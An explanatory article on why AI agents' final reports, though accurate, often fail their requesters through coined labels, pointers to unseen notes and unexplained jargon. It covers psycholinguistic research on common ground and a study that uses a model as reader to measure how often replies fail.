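# AI agents' technical reports that are accurate but unclear to the people who must act on them

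## What an agent's report has to do, and what its reader can see

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps, for example to run code or read files, before it answers. The person who gives it a job, such as analysing sales figures or repairing software, is the requester. When the agent stops working, it sends the requester a message about what it did, which is its reply. The requester often acts on the reply without reading anything else.

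An agent's reply can be accurate, and the work behind it sound, but the person who requested it may still be unable to tell what happened or what to do next. This happens when the reply relies on names and findings that came up only during the agent's work. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) defined this kind of failure in *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* and found it in more than half of the 480 replies they examined.

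### From instruction to reply

An agent runs in a loop. The model receives the instruction and writes a tool call, a short piece of text that makes a program do something, such as search an index, open a file, or run a test. The program's output goes into the model's context, which is the text the model works from when it writes next. The loop repeats until the model writes a message with no tool call, and that message goes to the requester.

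Long jobs overflow the context, so agents keep notes in files. The agents that Jiang and colleagues studied had standing instructions to keep a running file of what they had tried, what they had found and what was left. At the start of each new session, the software loaded the documents in the agent's folder as memory. Agents also go through compaction. In this study, once the text passed 60,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), the agent summarized its work, and the software replaced the history with that summary and the requester's first message. An agent that replies late in a job may therefore be working from a summary of its own notes.

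In one of these collaborations, a scripted requester wanted a small language model to come close to a large one at answering questions about long documents, and asked for a survey of the area and a few directions to try. The agent, Claude Opus 5, made 41 tool calls, including five to search a literature index, ten to open papers and 22 to run simulated studies. Its reply compared the results with "R07" and "R09", which were the index's codes for two of the papers, but the requester had never seen the index.

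Jiang and colleagues distinguish the requester context from the private context. The requester context is everything the requester has seen: their own messages and files, and the agent's earlier replies. The private context is everything the agent produced or received that the requester has not seen, including tool outputs, notes, summaries from compaction and memory from earlier sessions. Material the requester could look up but hasn't seen is still private, so a notes file in a shared folder is private context until the requester opens it. A name that the agent explained in last week's reply belongs to the requester context, though the requester may not remember it.

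Somebody with time and skill can read the work record, the full log of the agent's steps and their results, but most requesters delegated the job so that they would not have to. They are in the same position with status updates, the short messages or labels ("tests passing") that an agent sends during or after the work to report its progress.

### Done, faithful, usable

People easily confuse three questions about a finished job: whether the agent did the task, whether its report is faithful, and whether the report is usable. A report is faithful if it agrees with the work record and contains everything important, including caveats (statements that limit a result or warn of a problem). It is usable if the requester can understand it from what they have seen and gets the answer they asked for.

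Any two of these can hold without the third. Suppose a shop owner writes to an agent: "Repair the sign-up form on our website and tell me whether customers can use it again." The replies below are invented.

| What happened | What the agent wrote | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The form works again. | "H3 is in and the K path passes. Nothing else outstanding." | Usability |
| The form works again. The agent tested it in one browser. | "Yes, customers can sign up again. I tested the form in four browsers." | Faithfulness |
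| The repair failed, and the agent restored the old form. | "No, customers still cannot sign up. My repair failed, so I put the old form back." | The task |

The owner with the failed repair knows that it failed, but the owner who reads about H3 can't tell that their form works.

Each property also needs a different check. To see whether the agent did the task, one tries the form. To judge faithfulness, one compares the reply with the work record. Usability depends on the requester context alone, and a checker who has read the work record already knows what H3 is, so they can no longer tell whether it would puzzle the owner. Jiang and colleagues kept the checks separate by showing only the requester context to their human annotators and their reader model. The reader model is a language model that takes the requester's position and tests whether a reply makes sense from there.

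Under their definition, a reply is usable only if it answers the request, is in the requester's language, and contains only expressions that the requester can interpret from the reply itself and the requester context. An expression that the requester cannot interpret in this way is an information gap. Some gaps are coined labels: names, numbers or short forms, such as H3, that the agent introduced during its work. A reply can also fail by not answering the request, for example if it lists every change to the form in plain English but never tells the owner whether customers can sign up.

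### Common ground and the reader who was not there

Philosophers and psychologists described this problem between people long before there were AI agents. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) defines common ground as the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people share and know they share. People in a conversation keep adding to it by checking that they have understood each other well enough for their purpose, which Clark and Brennan call grounding. In one of their recorded examples, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he confirms, and only then does she answer no. On their account, Alan had not managed to ask his question when he first uttered it, because Barbara had not yet understood him.

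This checking takes little effort in conversation. A speaker can offer a rough phrase and let the listener help fix it, which often takes the two of them less effort than a perfect sentence would have. A writer doesn't get that help. Clark and Brennan compared seven media on eight features and credited email and letters with only two. The reader can reread the message, and the writer can revise it before sending. Repairs that the other person has to start take a great deal of effort, so it is better to fix the message beforehand. An agent's reply is much more like an email than a face-to-face conversation, so a rough phrase saves the agent effort but leaves the reader to work out the meaning alone.

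*Audience Design in Meaning and Reference* (Clark and Murphy, 1982) gave the name "audience design" to the way speakers fit each utterance to particular listeners. Speakers judge what knowledge they share with a listener from the communities they both belong to, the things they have experienced together and what has come up in their conversation. A requester and an agent share the vocabulary of the requester's trade, the files the requester supplied and the messages between them, but not the output of, say, the agent's tool call at step 19.

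Listeners assume that the speaker expected them to understand. Clark and Murphy report an experiment in which a researcher showed students a photograph of President Reagan beside his budget director, David Stockman, who was much less well known. When the researcher asked, "You know who this man is, don't you?", students took the question to be about Reagan. When the researcher asked instead whether they had any idea at all who "this man" was, only two of 20 thought of Reagan. Both questions used the words "this man", and the students worked out which man was meant from what the researcher seemed to expect them to know. If people read reports in this way, an unexplained label is worse than a blank, because the requester may suppose that they ought to know it, settle on the most likely meaning and never ask.

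Short names can work well between people who share common ground. In a study by Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), people describing unusual figures to a partner began with long descriptions and moved to short ones as the two built up common ground. With a new partner who had not taken part in the first conversation, their descriptions became less efficient again, even if the newcomer had overheard it all and seen the figures. The speakers evidently did not assume that short names established with one partner would work with the next.

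A language model can shorten its messages over a conversation without building the shared understanding that short messages rely on. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), pairs matched pictures of 12 baskets over four rounds, with one partner describing and the other picking. Pairs of humans used about 37 fewer descriptive words with each round and gained four percentage points of accuracy. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 described and a human picked, the descriptions shrank at the same rate, but accuracy fell by about 15 points a round. There were only 17 such pairs, and the model ran with its reasoning switched off and was told to write concise messages, so the result may not hold for a current agent with reasoning switched on.

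Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) treats talk as a cooperative effort and sets out the maxims that people expect one another to follow. Under the maxim of quantity, a speaker gives as much information as the exchange requires and no more. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects the helper to hand over four, not two or six. Under the maxim of manner, a speaker avoids obscurity and ambiguity, and is brief and orderly. A writer in a hurry can easily be brief but unclear. Truthfulness falls under a separate maxim, quality, which is one reason a report can be honest and still uncooperative. Because listeners assume cooperation, they also draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out, and a requester who reads nothing about a problem will tend to conclude that there was none. In delegated work, the requester bears the consequences of an obscure report, so Grice's remark that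 an obscure talker has mainly let down himself, not his audience, seems wrong there.

### Why informed writers misjudge their readers

If the remedy is to write for someone who knows less, the difficulty is that knowledge is hard to set aside. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, measured how hard. They had 51 business students predict the 1980 earnings of eight real companies from investment reports. Other students saw the same reports with the actual earnings filled in, and earned money for guessing what the first group had predicted. The paper models such a guess as a mixture:

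guess = w × (actual earnings) + (1 − w) × (uninformed group's prediction)

A student who completely ignored the extra information would have a w of 0, and one who behaved as if everybody knew the actual earnings would have a w of 1. If the uninformed group predicted $3 a share and actual earnings were $4, a w of 0.5 would give a guess of $3.50. The informed students' guesses generally shifted towards the actual earnings even though they were paid for accuracy, a bias called the curse of knowledge. Telling students after each guess what the uninformed group had predicted did not reduce the bias, but that comparison included only 13 students with feedback and 19 without. Trading on the guesses in a market cut the bias by about half. Nobody in these experiments had to explain anything to anyone, so they apply to reports only by analogy.

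Horton and Keysar (1996), in *When do speakers take into account common ground?*, tested whether speakers allow for what a listener cannot see. As the University of Edinburgh course text *Pragmatics > Common Ground* describes it, a participant had to describe a triangle to a partner who either could or could not see a second, smaller one. With unlimited time, speakers said "big triangle" only when both people could see the small one. Under time pressure, they stopped making the distinction. Horton and Keysar concluded that speakers plan their first wording without considering the listener, then check whether it suits the listener. This check apparently suffers when they hurry. Writers have more chance to revise than these speakers did, but the experiment shows that people, like AI agents, can fail to allow for what their audience doesn't know.

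Speakers can reveal private knowledge through their wording even when they want to hide it. *Perspective-Taking in Referential Communication* describes a game by Wardlow Lane and colleagues in which speakers hid one shape from their partner and were told not to help the partner guess it. Speakers who had hidden a large square were still very likely to call the visible one "the small square", which gave the hidden one away.

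The closest human parallel to a coined label is a name that only one partner has learned. *What's in a Name?* reviews studies in which researchers taught two people overlapping sets of names. Wu and Keysar found that speakers used names their partner hadn't learned more often when the two shared most of the other names, as if a large overlap made them careless about the exceptions. When Heller and colleagues repeated the study, however, speakers who used such a name almost always followed it with a description, whereas the shop owner who read "H3 is in" got only the name.

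### An invented report

The following case is invented. A company is changing the system that bills its customers, and the manager in charge writes to an agent: "Move our 2.4 million customer records to the new billing system and tell me whether we can switch over tonight." Some hours later this reply arrives:

> Migration done, v3-b green bar 2 flakes (pre-existing). Backfill ran skip-nulls, ~0.4% dropped, see notes §4. Rollback via R2. OK to flip.

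The manager has seen only these two messages about the work and must decide by evening. It is useful to try making the decision yourself before reading on, and to notice which words it depends on.

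## Finding the words a reader cannot understand

"I don't understand this" would be a fair answer to the billing report, but it gives the agent little to work on. A list of the words the manager didn't understand, with what the manager would need to know about each, is more useful. Finding these words requires only a patient reading of the reply and the requester context.

### Going through a reply by hand

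The procedure below combines the steps that Jiang and colleagues gave their human annotators with those they gave their reader model.

1. Take the requester's position. Read their messages, their files and the agent's earlier replies, and leave the work record closed.
2. Read the new reply once at normal speed, and mark each expression that stops you.
3. Write down a question for each mark: what does this mean, which thing does it refer to, or what would I have to know to follow it?
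4. Look for the answer in the text around the expression, then in the whole reply, then in the requester context. Copy out the passage that answers it.
5. If no passage answers the question, count the expression as an information gap.
6. Find the sentence that answers the request. If there isn't one, the reply fails, even if you understood every word.

A reply in a language other than the requester's fails without any of this.

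The questions should cover only what the reader needs to understand the message. A curious reader can always want more detail, so Jiang and colleagues instructed the reader model not to ask, for example, exactly how the agent would do something. They also dropped questions about plain file names and paths, since the requester can open the file. That seems right when the path only shows where to check the evidence, but not when the sentence makes no sense until the requester has opened the file.

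Writing the questions down helps. Newman, Soldaini and colleagues (2023), in *A Question Answering Framework for Decontextualizing User-facing Snippets from Scientific Documents*, asked five computer scientists to rewrite excerpts from papers so that they would make sense alone. Two of them began without writing questions. They left abbreviations or words like "they" unexplained and said they had lost track of what needed attention. The problem went away when they switched to writing questions first. Four of the five also found passages that explained one unfamiliar thing but contained another. If that happens in step 4, the search has to continue until it reaches something the requester knows.

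Copying out the answer also guards against thinking one has understood when one hasn't. Cruz and Lombrozo, in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, gave people circular explanations, such as that candy can give off light when crushed because it is crushed. People found these more satisfying when the researchers added technical language about colliding "charged leptons", and invented words such as "dryholysis" had a similar effect in other explanations. They apparently assumed that the jargon supplied what the explanation lacked. The effect shrank after they tried to answer a follow-up question that the circular explanation didn't help them answer. These were laypeople reading about science, but a requester could easily make the same assumption about "skip-nulls".

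Step 2 can miss words that the reader misunderstands, because the reader doesn't stop at them. *No BLT*, an article on medical acronyms, lists "AMA" as both "against medical advice" and "advanced maternal age". A doctor who thinks of one meaning has no reason to consider the other. *Auto-expansion software prompting reduces abbreviation use in electronic hospital discharge letters* describes a test of the six abbreviations that one Sydney hospital used most in its discharge letters. Up to 47% of local general practitioners misinterpreted them, even in context. It is therefore worth going over the reply again and questioning every code and abbreviation, including the ones that seemed clear. Jiang and colleagues automated a similar check, using a program to add a question about any identifier that appeared in the reply and the private context but not in the requester context.

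### Six kinds of failure

Jiang and colleagues classified the problems in the 258 replies that their reader model failed. The table's examples of an unanswered request and a wrong language are invented, and the others come from real replies.

| Kind of failure | Example | What the requester cannot tell | Share of failed replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer to unseen material | "R03" | Which paper this is | 46.1% |
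| Coined label | "crn_hierbm25_L" | What the agent gave this name to | 42.2% |
| Request not answered | A list of changes to a form, when the owner asked whether it works | Whether it works | 28.3% |
| Unexplained term | "CUPED adjustment" | What CUPED stands for | 23.6% |
| Wrong language | A reply in English to a request in Chinese | Possibly anything | 6.6% |
| Missing background | "confirm whether the difference between 80.2 and 76.0 is stable" | How large a sample the comparison used | 1.6% |

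The shares add up to more than 100% because a reply can fail in several ways. Pointers, coined labels, unexplained terms and missing background are all information gaps. Replies with any gap had 2.1 on average, so marking only the first would leave many unmarked.

The categories differ in what the requester can do about them. A requester who hasn't heard of CUPED, an established method that uses pre-experiment data to reduce noise in an experiment's results, can look it up, but "crn_hierbm25_L" can't be looked up because only the agent ever used it. The requester could find what a pointer such as "R03" refers to if they had the index. The boundaries between categories are not sharp. Two annotators who independently sorted 100 gaps agreed at a kappa of 0.68, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

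The 1.6% figure probably understates how often background is missing. The reader model could mark an unexplained code, but it had no text to mark when a premise was left out, and it was instructed not to ask for more detail.

Replies in the wrong language mostly affect people who don't write in English. *BabelArena* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in 23 languages. In a sample of runs where the agent strayed from the user's language, 91.2% of the switches were into English.

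Models fail in different ways. Of the 49 failed replies by Claude Opus 5, 65.3% contained a coined label and 61.2% a reference to material the reader had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol had only 18 failed replies, none with a coined label. Its usual faults were established terms left unexplained (eight replies, 44.4%) and requests left unanswered (seven replies, 38.9%). Jiang and colleagues concluded that the work itself does not force a model to put its working labels in a reply. The comparison is imperfect, however, because Claude typically went through five rounds of tool calls before replying and GPT-5.6 Sol only one, so Claude had more occasion to invent names. Still, someone checking Claude's replies should look hardest at names and codes, while someone checking GPT-5.6 Sol's should begin with step 6.

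Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide to another Claude model, warns that after many tool calls the model's messages can contain "dense arrow-chain shorthand" and references to thinking that the user never saw. An arrow chain such as "new index → timeout → old index" (an invented example) fits awkwardly into the six kinds. The reader may know every word in it but not whether an arrow means "caused", "replaced" or "and then I tried", so the arrow is the thing to mark.

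### A real reply, word by word

The reply that cited "R07" and "R09" is a harder example of the procedure. It was about getting a small language model to nearly match a large one.

Claude Opus 5 reported that "when I passed reader_size: 70B it was silently ignored". The reader model could not find what "reader_size: 70B" referred to in the reply or in the requester context. The name came from the agent's notes. A requester who knows the field could make a decent guess, since "70B" usually means a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and a "reader" is often the model that answers from the retrieved text. If so, the agent asked for a large model and the software ignored the setting. But this requester cares most about how small models compare with large ones, and would still not know which size of model produced the results.

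The agent then wrote that a technique called HyDE did better on scientific documents and worse on legal ones, "exactly R07's stated failure mode on exact-match lookups". The requester can work out from this that R07 is a paper describing a problem with exact-match lookups, but not which paper it is, so they can't read it or judge whether to trust it. "Replicates and refines R09" also leaves the paper unidentified.

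The reader model didn't mark "HyDE", a search method in which a language model drafts a hypothetical answer and the system looks for passages that resemble it. Jiang and colleagues had told the reader model to assume a professional background in the requester's field, and people who build search systems generally know the name. A sales director reading the same reply would not have understood the term.

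### The billing report decoded

Here is what the manager would mark in the billing report, with the answers that only the agent could have given.

| Expression | The manager's question | Kind of gap | What it meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| "v3-b" | What is this? | Coined label | The second configuration the agent tried |
| "green bar 2 flakes" | Is this good? | Unexplained term | The automated tests passed, except two that fail on and off |
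| "skip-nulls" | What did it skip? | Coined label | The agent left out customers with no country on file |
| "notes §4" | What is in there? | Pointer to unseen material | A section of the agent's own notes |
| "R2" | How would we go back? | Coined label | Restore last night's backup, which takes about three hours and loses the day's orders |

"Backfill", which means copying existing records into a new system, might be a sixth. The reply does pass step 6, because "OK to flip" clearly answers yes to the question about switching over. But that makes the reply more dangerous, since a busy manager could act on those three words and ignore the rest.

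Counting gaps doesn't show which of them matter. "v3-b" is a gap, but the manager could make the decision without learning what it means. "R2" is also one gap, but the manager needs to understand it, because "Rollback via R2" sounds like a simple undo when it would actually lose the company a day's orders.

"Skip-nulls" could mislead a technical manager more than a non-technical one, who would know to ask what it meant. Whole customers are missing from the new system, and they are the "~0.4% dropped". But programmers call an empty field a null, so a manager who knows the word might think the agent had copied every customer and skipped only the blank fields.

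### Clear to whom?

"Flakes" is normal English among software engineers, so "unclear" needs a more exact definition.

Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), in *Decontextualization*, supplied most of one. Decontextualization is the rewriting of a sentence so that people can understand it without the text around it. For a sentence *s* in a context *c*, a rewritten sentence *s′* succeeds on two conditions:

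- a reader can interpret *s′* in the empty context, with no text before it;
- *s′* in the empty context is true in exactly the same circumstances as *s* was in *c*.

One example comes from a Wikipedia page on Croatia at the football World Cup: "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final". For a reader to understand the sentence on its own, "their" must be replaced with "the Croatia national football team's", and "in the FIFA World Cup" must be added.

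Choi and colleagues deliberately left implied meaning out of the definition. If Susan asks whether Croatia has ever won the World Cup and Jon replies with the sentence about the 2018 final, she gathers that the answer is no. Under the definition, a rewrite of Jon's sentence doesn't have to preserve that "no". Likewise, every sentence in a report can stand alone and the report can still fail to answer the request, so step 6 has to be a separate check.

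Jiang and colleagues kept the idea of interpretability but replaced the empty context with the requester context, so an agent's reply only has to make sense to the owner who asked for it. The reply can mention "the sign-up form" without explanation if the owner's message was about that form.

This does not settle what the reader already knows. Choi and colleagues made no explicit assumption about that and told their annotators to use their judgement. One annotator only named the American Baking Competition, another added that it was a reality competition television series, and both versions counted as valid. Newman and colleagues had the same problem with a model that generated the questions. One question was "What is ROUGE score?", which is reasonable for most readers but poor for an expert in automatic summarization, where ROUGE is a standard measure. *Improving Zero-shot Sentence Decontextualisation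 with Content Selection and Planning* (2025) still treats deciding which context a reader needs as an open problem.

The definition should therefore include the reader's knowledge. An expression is an information gap *for a particular reader* if interpreting it requires information that isn't in the reply, the requester context or what that reader already knows.

People in the same profession can differ widely in which terms they know. In *Personalized Jargon Identification for Enhanced Interdisciplinary Communication*, Guo, Chang and colleagues (2023) had 11 computer scientists rate 956 terms from research abstracts in other fields. All 11 agreed on whether a term was familiar for only 19% of the terms, and they split about evenly on 15%. In *Explain Less, Understand More*, Wu, Wang and Guo (2025) trained models on these ratings to predict which terms a given person would know. Models trained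 on that person's own ratings reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy, out of 100) of 77.9, compared with 64.7 for models trained on the other ten people's ratings and 54.6 for models given only the person's publications. The sample is small, but the results suggest asking requesters what they know instead of inferring it from their job titles.

The objection that some jargon is legitimate therefore applies only to established terms, which save time among people who share them. Explaining "flakes" to an engineer would waste the engineer's time. One could reasonably dispute whether some of the unexplained terms that Jiang and colleagues counted needed explaining, depending on who the requester is. But no professional training would tell an engineer or a manager what "crn_hierbm25_L" or "R2" meant, because those names don't come from any profession.

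Spelling out the abbreviation of an established term may not be enough to make it clear. Grossman Liu, Russell and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Expansion of Abbreviations and Acronyms on Patient Comprehension*, randomly assigned 60 patients with heart failure to read ten medical terms either abbreviated or in full. Overall comprehension was 62% for the abbreviations and 95% for the full terms. Only 20% understood "HF", the abbreviation for their own illness, but everyone understood "heart failure". Comprehension of "MI" rose only from 37% to 53% when it was written out as "myocardial infarction", and the difference was not statistically significant. These patients needed the everyday term, "heart attack". In step 4, then, a passage that expands an abbreviation counts as an answer only if the requester knows the longer words.

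Even a real definition can leave a text hard to read. Lab Manager's *Jargon Kills Interest in Science* describes an experiment by Hillary Shulman and colleagues in which people read paragraphs about science with or without jargon. People found the paragraphs with jargon harder to read, whether or not they had definitions. In Social Science Space's *jargon may be even worse for communicating complexity than you thought* (2020), Shulman attributes this to readers already feeling that the message isn't meant for them. A reply that defines a dozen coined labels might pass every step of the procedure and still be tedious to read, and it would usually be better without the labels.

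The requester may not point out the gaps either. Hamilton (2025), in *Workplace Jargon Hurts Employee Morale, Collaboration, Study Finds*, describes research in which heavy jargon at work made employees less confident and less likely to ask colleagues for information. A manager who never asks what R2 is may not want to look ignorant.

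## Measuring how often reports fail, with a model as the reader

Going through a reply by hand works for one report but is slow for hundreds, so Jiang and colleagues gave the job to a language model and had people check it. Their reader model adapts the question-and-answer method of Newman and colleagues, who found in 2023 that models rewrote excerpts easily but struggled to ask the right questions and find the answers. A reader model has to ask questions and find answers too, so its verdicts need checking before anyone relies on them.

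### How the reader model works

The reader model is a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched off. Jiang and colleagues call it twice for each reply and use ordinary code for the rest.

1. In the first call, the model receives the requester context and the new reply. The prompt tells it to act as the person who wrote the requests, who knows the field but hasn't seen the agent's work.
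2. The model lists the questions this person would need answered to understand the reply. Each one asks for a definition, a reference (which thing does this mean?) or some background, and the model must copy out the words of the reply that raised it.
3. In the same call, the model decides whether the requester's latest message asked for anything. If it did, the model copies out the sentence that best answers it, or writes "NONE".
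4. By word matching, code adds a question about any identifier, such as a run name, that the reply shares with the private context but not with the requester context.
5. Code removes any question about a plain file name or path.
6. In the second call, the model searches the reply and then the requester context for an answer to each question, and must copy out a passage that supports it. A question without such a passage counts as an information gap.
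7. Code works out the language of the reply from the script its characters belong to.

One gap, however minor, is enough to fail a reply, and so is the wrong language or a missing answer.

Word matching adds some of the questions that the model misses. For example, it would have added the question about "R07", the label for a paper in the reply about long documents, even if the model had missed it.

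The quotation in step 6 keeps the model from filling gaps in the report with outside information. A model could easily infer what "70B" means, but it can't quote a sentence that the report doesn't contain. The quotation doesn't help if the model never generates a question about a term, which may happen when it can already interpret the term. Word matching catches some of these missed terms, but only identifiers.

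### Four projects and 480 replies

Jiang and colleagues wrote the requester's messages in advance for four projects. Two projects were in Chinese, one on finding mislabelled examples in a dataset and one on a price change for a subscription product. The other two were in English, one on answering questions about long documents with a small model and one on redesigning how new users get started with software. Each project had 15 messages over three sessions, so running all four with eight models produced 32 collaborations and 480 replies. The agents' general instructions didn't mention who would read the replies, so the results show what the models do by default.

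The script gave every model the same requests, which makes the models easier to compare. But the scripted requester never wrote back to ask "what is R07?" A real requester might have asked, and the answer would then have been part of the requester context for the rest of the project. Under the script, a name that the agent never explained could cause one reply after another to fail. The failure rates could therefore be too high for requesters who ask questions, though they may be about right for those who don't.

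### How many replies failed

The reader model failed 258 of the 480 replies, or 54%, with a 95% interval of 47.5% to 60%. Each model wrote 60 replies.

| Model | Replies that failed | 95% interval | Replies with a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 82% | 75–90% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 65% | 53–77% | 63% |
| MiniMax M3 | 53% | 37–70% | 37% |
| GLM-5.3 | 52% | 43–60% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 42–62% | 43% |
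| Qwen3.6 Plus | 50% | 33–67% | 42% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48% | 38–57% | 45% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% | 22–42% | 20% |

Jiang and colleagues calculated these intervals by repeatedly sampling the collaborations at random, with replacement, and recalculating the rate each time. This is reasonable for the overall rate, which is based on 32 collaborations. Each model has only four, which allow just 35 different combinations, so its interval is a rough guide. The intervals for the six models in the middle of the table overlap too much to rank them. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are clearly far apart, but Claude also did more work before each reply, and replies after long work failed more often.

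The topic seems to affect the failure rate more than the language does. Failure rates ranged from 41% for the subscription price to 66% for the mislabelled examples, but the rate was 53% for the two Chinese projects combined and 54% for the two English ones.

Gaps caused most of the failures. The reader model found at least one gap in 222 replies, which is 46% of all replies and 86% of the failed ones. In 128 of the 222, the first gap came in the opening third. Many of these replies had several gaps, so even if the gaps had fallen at random, about 114 replies would have had their first gap there. The count of 128 therefore doesn't show that agents put their worst writing first.

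Newer models may write more clearly. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that testers found Claude Fable 5.2 clearer than earlier Fable and Mythos models. The statement includes no failure rate and no comparison with Opus 5.

### Checking the reader model against people

Five researchers from different fields, including educational technology and transport, each read the same 300 replies. They read every collaboration from the beginning, saw only what the requester would have seen, and could not look anything up. They gave each reply one of three labels: (1) readable as it stands, (2) readable once someone adds missing information, or (3) beyond repair or not an answer. A reply counted as a failure if most of the researchers gave it the second or third label.

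The majority failed 191 replies and passed 109. The reader model failed 171 of the replies that the majority failed, and 34 of those it passed.

| | People fail it | People pass it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader model fails it | 171 | 34 | 205 |
| Reader model passes it | 20 | 75 | 95 |
| Total | 191 | 109 | 300 |

Four common measures of agreement come from this table.

- **Accuracy** is the share of replies on which the reader model and the majority agree: (171 + 75) / 300 = 82%.
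- **Sensitivity** is the share of bad replies that the reader model catches: 171 / 191 = 90%.
- **Specificity** is the share of good replies that it passes: 75 / 109 = 69%.
- **Cohen's kappa** is the agreement beyond what chance would produce.

Kappa is needed because accuracy can flatter a poor judge. A program that failed every reply without reading it would be right 64% of the time here, since people failed 191 of the 300. To calculate kappa, one first works out how often two judges would agree if each kept its own failure rate but handed out its verdicts at random. The reader model failed 205 of the 300 replies and people failed 191, so:

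chance agreement = (205/300 × 191/300) + (95/300 × 109/300) = 0.435 + 0.115 = 0.55

kappa = (0.82 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) = 0.60

The program that fails everything would score a kappa of 0.

The reader model's kappa of 0.60 isn't high for a model that stands in for people. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews ten studies that compared model judges with experts, and their median kappa was 0.78. But agreement depends on how hard the judgement is. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) makes this point about a kappa of 0.59 between a model and people, noting that its human experts reached only 0.72 with one another. For agents' replies, each annotator's kappa with the majority of the other four was between 0.57 and 0.68. The reader model's kappa with the majority of all five was higher than two of the annotators' and lower than three.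 This comparison slightly favours the reader model, since a majority of five is a steadier target than a majority of four, but the model seems to agree with people about as well as one more person would.

People also took longer over replies that the majority failed (a median of 85 seconds) than over those the majority passed (50 seconds). This is consistent with gaps slowing readers down, but the comparison doesn't account for differences in length.

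### Where the reader model goes wrong

The reader model wrongly failed 34 of the 109 replies that people accepted, or 31%. Most of these were close calls. For 23 of them, at least one of the five annotators had also failed the reply, while all five had passed the other 11. The model passed only nine of the 139 replies that all five annotators failed.

The number of gaps says more than the verdict does. The counts below follow from the percentages that Jiang and colleagues give.

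| Gaps the reader model found | Replies | People failed | Share people failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 108 | 28 | 26% |
| One | 75 | 53 | 71% |
| Two or more | 117 | 110 | 94% |

Of the 34 false alarms, 22 were replies with exactly one gap. Failing only replies with two or more gaps would cut the false alarms from 34 to seven of the 109 good replies, but it would catch only 110 of the 191 bad ones. That rule would suit a team that can repair only a few replies and wants to start with the worst. It may be too lenient for a reply about whether to switch over a billing system, where even one gap could matter.

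A reply can have no gaps and still be unclear. People failed 28 of the 108 replies without gaps, about a quarter. The reader model had failed eight of these 28 for another reason, such as not answering the request. The other 20 passed all of its checks, so people failed about one in five of the 95 replies that the model passed.

The reader model is less reliable for listing what to fix. It found only 61% of the expressions that a majority of annotators had marked, so an agent that repaired everything the model listed could still leave its requester stuck. Of the gaps the model found, 68% fell on words that at least one annotator had marked. It was much better at judging whether a reply gave a result at all, agreeing with most annotators on 290 of the 300 replies.

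### Is the true failure rate 54%?

The reader model makes more false alarms than misses, so its failure rate could be too high. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction for this, which statisticians first developed for imperfect medical tests. For failures, it is:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

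With the reader model's figures, this gives:

(0.5375 + 0.688 − 1) / (0.895 + 0.688 − 1) = 0.39

So the true rate could be about 39%, give or take more than ten points. This correction assumes that the reader model makes mistakes at the same rate on the 480 replies as on the 300 that people labelled. But the two sets differed, with the reader model marking 68% of the 300 as failures and 54% of the 480.

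A later experiment on rewriting also gives direct evidence against such a large correction. Annotators judged 83 of the agents' original replies, and on average 52% of the annotators who saw a reply failed it. The reader model failed 51% of the same replies, but would have failed about 62% if it had made mistakes at its earlier rates. Its misses and false alarms apparently cancelled out this time, though 83 replies from ten collaborations is a small sample. Overall, the evidence supports a failure rate of "about half" better than "more than half", and the true rate could still be around 40%.

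Comparisons between models need more care. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was 30%, slightly below the reader model's 31% false alarm rate, so the formula gives GPT-5.6 Sol a true failure rate of minus 2%. Either people would accept nearly everything GPT-5.6 Sol wrote or, more plausibly, the reader model raises fewer false alarms on its replies than on other models'. The same formula raises Claude Opus 5's failure rate from 82% to 87%. The gap between the two models is so large that their order is probably right, but the corrected figures are too unreliable to quote.

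A scorer whose error rate varies between the conditions being compared can create differences that aren't there. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked six models about invented films, cities and scientists, then followed up with different prompts. An automatic scorer flagged answers that made unsupported claims. It agreed with a reference rater on 92% of answers overall, but its false alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt. On 300 matched cases, two of the prompts differed by 9.3 points according to the scorer but only 2.3 points according to the reference rater. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the reference rater was also a language model and the 33.3% comes from only 21 answers.

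Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in comparisons between models. Fiedler measured judges by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. The reader model scores 0.58 on this measure. On biology questions, one of Fiedler's judges scored 0.38 on one model's answers but only 0.09 on another's. When Fiedler corrected both models' results with the same error rates, one comparison ranked the worse model higher with high confidence.

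Model judges tend to favour their own output, but the reader model, Gemini, avoids this bias because it belongs to none of the seven model families that Jiang and colleagues tested.

### Using the reader model elsewhere

Anyone adopting the method should first check whether their requesters resemble the one in the prompt, who has a professional background in the field. Jiang and colleagues checked the reader model only for that kind of reader. A manager who doesn't know the field would understand fewer of the words. Describing such a manager in the prompt may not be enough to make the model read like one. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) found that models told to read like schoolchildren still put together information from the whole text, which young readers often can't do. *KnowledgeGain* (2026) describes a similar problem with models told to act like an average student, which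 stay far more accurate than human readers. A model told to act as a confused manager could likewise understand "flakes" and never ask about it.

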